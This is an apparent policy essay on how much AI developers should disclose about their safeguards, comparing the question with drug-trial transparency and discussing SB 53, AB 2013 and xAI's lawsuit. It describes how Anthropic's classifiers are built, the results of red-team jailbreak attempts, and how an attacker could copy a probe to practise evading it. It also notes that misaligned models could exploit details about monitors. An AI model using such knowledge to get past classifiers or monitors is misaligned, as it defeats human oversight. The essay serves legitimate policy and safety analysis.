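A drug company cannot sell a medicine until the regulator approves it, so it has a strong reason to supply whatever the regulator asks for. An AI developer needs no approval to release a model, and under the Code it can even deliver the full Model Report after release.

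Turner and colleagues could detect the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had a list of all the trials, with the methods fixed in advance. Nobody has such a list for tests of AI safeguards. Suppose a developer runs ten sets of attacks on its classifiers and reports the four that went best. An outsider comparing the system card with the Model Report might find only those four in both. The Code asks for the results of relevant evaluations, but the developer reports them after the fact. To detect missing tests, outsiders would first need a register of planned safeguard tests, which need not reveal how the developer built the safeguards.

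Study reports follow a common structure, and trials of antidepressants all compare a drug with a placebo, so researchers can combine dozens of them into one figure. AI developers, by contrast, test their safeguards with their own prompts, attackers and scoring. If one company reports that its model resisted 95% of attacks and another reports 90%, the second may still have better safeguards if its test was tougher. Publishing both companies' files in full would let readers see that the tests differ, but would not make the results comparable. The Tamiflu trials had the same problem because they left pneumonia undefined, even though medicine has far more experience of setting standards.

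Regulators have released evidence on whether drugs work but kept manufacturing processes confidential. Doctors lose little by this, because they need to know what a drug does to patients, and manufacturing details would not help them choose a treatment.

People who depend on AI safeguards are mostly in the same position as doctors. A hospital that buys a model needs to know how often its refusals fail, but not what reward was used to train them. Researchers who want to improve refusal training are more like rival drug manufacturers, because they want to know how the product was made. Medicines regulators have never disclosed that information, so the precedent gives these researchers little support.

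Test results are harder to separate from production methods in AI than in medicine. A factory makes every pill to the same specification, so doctors can apply trial results from one batch to the next. A developer may retrain a model within months, and nobody can tell whether earlier test results still apply without knowing what changed. Regulators therefore have a better reason to ask how an AI model was made than doctors have to ask how a drug was made.

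Publishing the prompts that defeat a classifier would help people who want to defeat it, a security risk that publishing a drug's trial results doesn't pose. The sensitive parts of a clinical study report are mainly personal details, which a company can anonymise without losing the result. In a safeguard test, a successful attack is itself the result. This is a reason to withhold the attack, but a developer could still publish the success rate, for example that 12 of 400 expert attempts got through, and add the techniques once it has fixed the weaknesses.

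AI models are replaced faster than drugs. The FDA approved Tamiflu in 1999, and governments still had it in their stockpiles when Roche handed over its reports fourteen years later. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and began releasing its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. If the AI Office took 120 days to publish a file, as EMA may, many readers would get it after the model had been replaced. A late file would still be useful, because developers reuse methods from one model to the next and a weakness in one version often helps researchers decide where to look in another. Fast replacement also weakens the case for long secrecy, at least for test results, since a competitor gains little from knowing the refusal rate of a model nobody uses.

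Sorting the AI documents by what they contain gives a more useful answer than asking whether the files as a whole should be open.

| AI document or detail | Closest counterpart in medicine | Open in medicine? |
|---|---|---|
| Results of safeguard tests, including harmless requests blocked | Results in a clinical study report | Yes, after redaction |
| How testers ran them: number of attempts, attackers' skill, access | Trial protocol | Yes, after redaction |
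| A government institute's findings on a model | FDA review | Yes, for approved drugs |
| Refusal examples, rewards, order of training steps | Manufacturing process | No |
| Classifier thresholds | Dose | Yes, but attackers could exploit a threshold |
| Working attacks | No good counterpart | n/a |

In a Model Report, the evaluation results, the test methods and the comparison of risk with and without mitigations resemble a study report. The description of the training method resembles the manufacturing section, as do most of the training entries in the Code's documentation form. An authority that followed the medicines model would publish the evaluations by default, require the developer to justify each redaction, and keep the training description confidential.

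The AI Office would also have to write its own assessments. Turner and colleagues did not need the companies' study reports for the antidepressant study, because FDA staff had already assessed every trial in writing. The AI Office makes no approval decision that would require it to write a similar assessment of each model's safeguards, so even a generous access policy could leave researchers with only the developer's own account.

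## Should the rules ask how mitigations were built?

Medicines regulators publish evidence on whether a drug works but keep the manufacturing process secret. Lawmakers can require one of three levels of detail from AI developers: a statement that the developer has dealt with a risk (assurance), the name and test results of each mitigation (results), or a description of how the developer built it (construction). SB 53 falls between assurance and results, while the EU's documentation form requires a few details about construction.

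### One safeguard at each level

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers make a good test case because the company has published far more about them than any law requires. The classifiers screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described a redesign.

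Anthropic could provide assurance in one sentence, by stating that it has assessed the risk that Claude helps someone build such a weapon and has reduced that risk to an acceptable level.

To report results, Anthropic would name the classifiers and give the figures. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the redesigned system flagged 0.05% of requests. Hired attackers spent about 1,736 hours on roughly 198,000 attempts to get past it. They found one high-risk flaw, which the researchers define as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. Nobody found a method that got all eight answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

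For construction, Anthropic would describe steps like these:

1. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals.
2. A model without safety training writes questions on each subject, with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Anthropic multiplies these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known jailbreak tricks. It also has a model invent new attacks.
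4. It fine-tunes a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to recognise harmful exchanges.
5. It trains a probe, a much simpler classifier that reads the numbers Claude computes internally as it writes a reply. The probe needs almost no extra computing.
6. The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. The system then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier.

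This is still not the whole recipe. Sharma and colleagues left out some details "to preserve system security".

### What each reader would gain

| Reader | Assurance | Results | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A claim, with nothing to check it against | Figures to question and compare with the next model's | A way to tell which later changes would make the figures out of date |
| Rival | Nothing | A target, and evidence that it is reachable | A design that costs 3.5% as much to run as the one before |
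| Researcher | Nothing | Evidence on how well classifiers hold up under long attack | A method to repeat on open models |
| Attacker | Nothing | The subjects screened and the effort experts needed | Enough to train a similar classifier and practise against it |

A regulator would learn from the construction details that the probe reads the internal workings of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic has to train a new probe for each new model. Without those details, a regulator might assume that the results of the 1,736 hours of attacks also apply to the next release.

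Detailed results are useful even when a developer doesn't disclose how it built a mitigation. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the old design. But they also measured their own version of the old design, which refused only 0.073% of requests, so most of the apparent improvement came from something other than the redesign. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer requests than the final one.

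The raw counts also allow a check on the claim that the new system is the most robust. Attackers found 13 high-risk flaws in the old design in about 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would find between three and four flaws on average in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The new system is probably harder to break, but the one flaw found in it is too few to be sure.

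An attacker who knew how the probe was built could train a similar one on an open model and look for ways past it without Anthropic noticing the failed attempts. The copy would be imperfect because the real probe depends on Claude's internal workings, which outsiders can't see.

### Reasons to ask for less

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the trade-secret argument most forcefully. It is suing to overturn a California law on training data and told the court that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In a Supreme Court brief for a pharmaceutical-industry case, xAI (2026) called protecting those datasets critical to its competitive position. The same reasoning applies to safety methods. A rival that copied Anthropic's redesign would get the lower running costs without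 paying for the research.

But Anthropic published the design, and OpenAI had already described its own two-stage screening for biology, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. Evidently neither company expected publication to do it much harm. Both cases concern screening systems, though, so they are weaker evidence about what a company would lose by publishing the examples and rewards used in its refusal training. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, defend the California law as the equivalent of an ingredient label. That comparison supports naming each mitigation but not disclosing how it was built, since ingredient labels don't include recipes.

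The security argument is that describing a safeguard publicly helps people get around it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, add that misaligned models could use the information too. They separate alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. They think describing a monitor or classifier could reveal specific vulnerabilities, but describing alignment practices usually does not.

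This distinction is useful but doesn't settle the question for refusal training. Refusal training counts as an alignment practice because it shapes behaviour, but it is also what jailbreaks are designed to defeat. If a developer published that nearly all its refusal examples were in English, attackers would know to try other languages.

Cryptographers assume that attackers know a system's design, and keep only a short key secret. A classifier has no key that its owner can change after a leak, so publishing everything about it would be riskier than publishing a cipher's design. But the sensitive parts are mostly specific details, such as working attacks and gaps in the training data. A developer can withhold those and still disclose that it trained a probe and a classifier on synthetic examples.

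Writing the documents also places a burden on developers. Charnock and colleagues expect most of it to come at the start, when a company lists its internal models and sets up a reporting process, since later reports can reuse existing material. They did not estimate how much money or staff time this would take. Regulators would also have to read the documents, and the AI Office has few experts to do it.

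Detailed rules could also lock in current practices too early. The Carnegie report on SB 53 describes this as half of an "evidence dilemma": acting too soon can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks. Anthropic's classifiers show how quickly a form could become outdated. The 2025 design had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. By January 2026, the company had found that attackers could disguise a reply so that it looked harmless without the question, and it switched to a classifier that reads both together. A 2025 form with one box for each kind of classifier would have had no place for the new design, but an open question about how the developer trained and tested its safeguards would still have worked.

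### Reasons to ask for more

A developer's claims are easier to check when they are specific. In June 2025, the expert panel that Governor Newsom convened argued for independent verification in its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) quotes. Citing the tobacco industry, the panel warned that companies can distort what the public understands even when evidence is available, and concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient".

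Charnock and colleagues concede that a report's contents may be hard to verify from outside. That is a better argument for giving outsiders access than for longer reports. They cite the case of David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not have reported these because it did not know about them. A description of the monitoring would still have helped Rein decide where to start.

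Disclosure could also spread methods that work. Charnock and colleagues think developers will improve their internal practices when competitors publicly do better, because they want a reputation as the best in their class. If developers also had to describe how they built their mitigations, competitors could adopt the same methods. But companies may invest less in safety research if they have to give the results to rivals. Charnock and colleagues also see a risk that developers will point to competitors with weaker governance to justify their own.

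Details of how a mitigation was built also show researchers whether anyone uses their work. Cunningham and colleagues write that their method of training the probe is closely related to one McKenzie and colleagues published in 2025. McKenzie's group can therefore see that a large company found a similar approach worth using in a production system, and what it changed. Anthropic averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens (short pieces of text) so that one stray high score wouldn't flag a whole reply. It found this worked best with a training rule that gives most weight to the passages the probe scores as most suspicious.

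A researcher who only wants to know whether a technique is in use doesn't need to know exactly how it was built. A statement such as "We use probes on the model's internal activations" would be enough, and it would not reveal the settings or the training data. Rules could require developers to name their techniques publicly without requiring them to publish full details of how they were built.

### What the proposals would require

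Charnock and colleagues wrote the most specific list. It covers models that a developer uses internally for sensitive work such as AI research, generating training data and maintaining its own systems. The researchers propose a report whenever that use changes significantly and at least every 90 days. If a developer can't answer every question on the list, they would start with four:

- which worrying behaviours it monitors its models for, and how it plans to respond;
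- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones;
- which safety mitigations it applies to the internal models;
- what share of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how.

The full list also includes a question about how the developer stress-tested its safeguards, for example by trying to get a model to fool the monitors consistently. These questions are mostly about results. The fourth question comes closest to covering how mitigations are built, because it concerns how people check the process that produces the next model. The researchers propose publishing high-level summaries and sending sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They recognise that developers could treat a list like theirs as the most they need to disclose.

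ARI cares more about whether a mitigation is good enough than about how a company describes it. It points out that SB 53 would let a large company publish a framework in which it says it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. ARI wants a federal law that would let agencies set minimum safety measures, based on the best practices in companies' own commitments, and change what frameworks must contain. Writing such standards well would require an agency to know a fair amount about how mitigations are built, since it can't tell developers to match the best classifier without knowing what makes it the best.

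Carnegie's report, by Ziosi and a dozen others, also examines how detailed frameworks should be, and lists several contributors' new jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led Newsom's panel, is now at Anthropic, and Michael Chen is at Cal OES. Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins joined Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, joined OpenAI. According to the report, they finished their work on it before they moved. Anthropic and OpenAI must write frameworks, and Cal OES is the state office that receives confidential filings. These moves don't show bias in either direction, but they are relevant when weighing the report's advice.

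### Safety cases

Safety cases, the structured arguments that Newsom's panel wanted the public to see, offer another way to decide how much detail to require about how mitigations were built. With a safety case, a developer has to disclose whatever its argument depends on.

The reasoning of Sharma and colleagues could form the core of a case for Anthropic's classifiers:

1. A novice can't check scientific claims, so needs reliable and detailed answers to many linked questions to build a weapon.
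2. Only a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every question in a field, would provide them.
3. Skilled attackers searched for a universal jailbreak for a long time and found none.
4. Real attackers are no more capable or persistent than the ones hired for the test.

The fourth step is the weakest. Hired attackers also failed to find a universal jailbreak in an intermediate version of the redesign. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert attackers outside the bounty programme found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. Anthropic would need to argue that novices lack such tools, or that the final version would have withstood these attacks. A reader who saw only the hired attackers' results would not know that this step was in doubt.

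Safety cases could also reduce paperwork. Charnock and colleagues cite a proposal by Delaney and colleagues that developers update their reports when something invalidates the previous safety case, with more detail after a larger rise in capability or risk. If a developer retrained its probe for a new model, the safety case would need new test results. It might also need them if the model's supported languages changed, but not if the company's website did. If developers judge for themselves whether the case is still valid, they have the same leeway they have in deciding which modifications are "substantial" under SB 53.

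### xAI's lawsuit

xAI's case tests how much a state can make an AI developer publish. The law it challenges, AB 2013, requires developers of public generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training data. It covers twelve topics and applies whatever the company's size. One topic is whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and for what purpose. A developer that removed papers on dangerous pathogens would therefore have to disclose something about it, which SB 53 does not require.

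xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, it argues that the law unlawfully compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, destroys its property by exposing trade secrets, and is too vague. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that it called the law a "roadmap" for competitors.

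On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between products. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He saw "a distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would win on this point.

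Bernal accepted that datasets could in principle qualify as trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. The company had not shown how its datasets differed from competitors'. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without suing.

xAI appealed, calling the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports the phrase). It wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show a compelling interest and a closely fitted rule. California wants a more relaxed test than Bernal used. So does Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, which argues in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that the law informs users without unduly burdening xAI's speech.

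The appeal judges heard the case on 18 November. According to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026), they appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent rulings upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate. One of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so the underlying claims will still need a ruling.

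Transformer warns that a broad First Amendment ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. Even intermediate scrutiny gives companies a stronger basis to sue. A narrower win on trade secrets or vagueness would be less dangerous to those laws.

A rule that required developers to publish how they built a safeguard would be easier to challenge on trade secret grounds than AB 2013 is. xAI couldn't identify a specific secret when it challenged AB 2013, but a company told to publish its refusal examples could. SB 53 reduces this problem by allowing redactions for trade secrets, while the exemptions in AB 2013 cover only certain security, aviation and defence systems. A confidential filing would reduce it further by keeping the secret from rivals, and would be easier to defend as no more extensive than necessary.

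A ruling on climate disclosure may point to another limit. In November, the same appeals court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the requirements on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). If the court is distinguishing facts about a company's own conduct from judgements about risk, requiring a developer to disclose the results of its safeguard tests looks legally safer than requiring it to disclose its assessment of catastrophic risk.

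Even if California wins, the disclosures may not be useful. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. xAI's summary is similarly broad. A safety researcher would learn almost nothing about filtering from these categories.

### Four compromises

The first compromise is to give the regulator the full detail and the public a summary. Charnock and colleagues favour this for sensitive information, which would go through the secure channels that auditors use in other industries. For Anthropic's classifiers, the regulator could hold the training data and blocking thresholds while the public saw the refusal rate and the attack results. This arrangement addresses most of the security and trade-secret objections but does little to spread good methods.

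Delayed publication would help researchers more. Charnock and colleagues suggest a short delay for some information about how internal models relate to public ones. A developer could similarly publish how it built a safeguard once it had replaced that safeguard. Anthropic came close to this when Cunningham and colleagues described weaknesses in the old classifiers alongside the new design. The risk is that other developers still use the old design. A rival that had copied the design in the 2025 paper would have learned of the weaknesses at the same time as its attackers. A regulator could reduce that risk by warning other developers first.

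Pooled reports would combine several companies' answers without naming the companies. A report might show, for example, that five of eight developers use probes and two have stopped filtering biology papers. Researchers would then learn which techniques companies use in real products and which they abandon. To protect secrets, an authority could leave out any method that fewer than three developers use, as statistical offices often do with figures that would identify a firm. The reports would then lag behind the best private practice, as regulators' guidance does.

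A standard template would make it much easier for outsiders to compare safeguards if every developer used it. Cunningham and colleagues already use a small one for Anthropic's own systems, giving each design's running cost, refusal rate on real traffic and number of high-risk flaws per thousand attempts. Developers could report those figures along with the raw counts and the attackers' time and skill. The template could also have a public line for the techniques used and a confidential section on how the developer built each one.

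A list of questions would be easier to defend in court than a general demand for detail. Bernal rejected the vagueness claim at this stage partly because AB 2013 follows "high-level summary" with a precise list. The regulator would need to revise the questions as methods change, and developers would have an incentive to score well on whatever the questions measured. A company could lower its flaw rate by hiring weaker attackers, so questions about who attacked the system, for how long and with what tools would matter as much as the rate itself.
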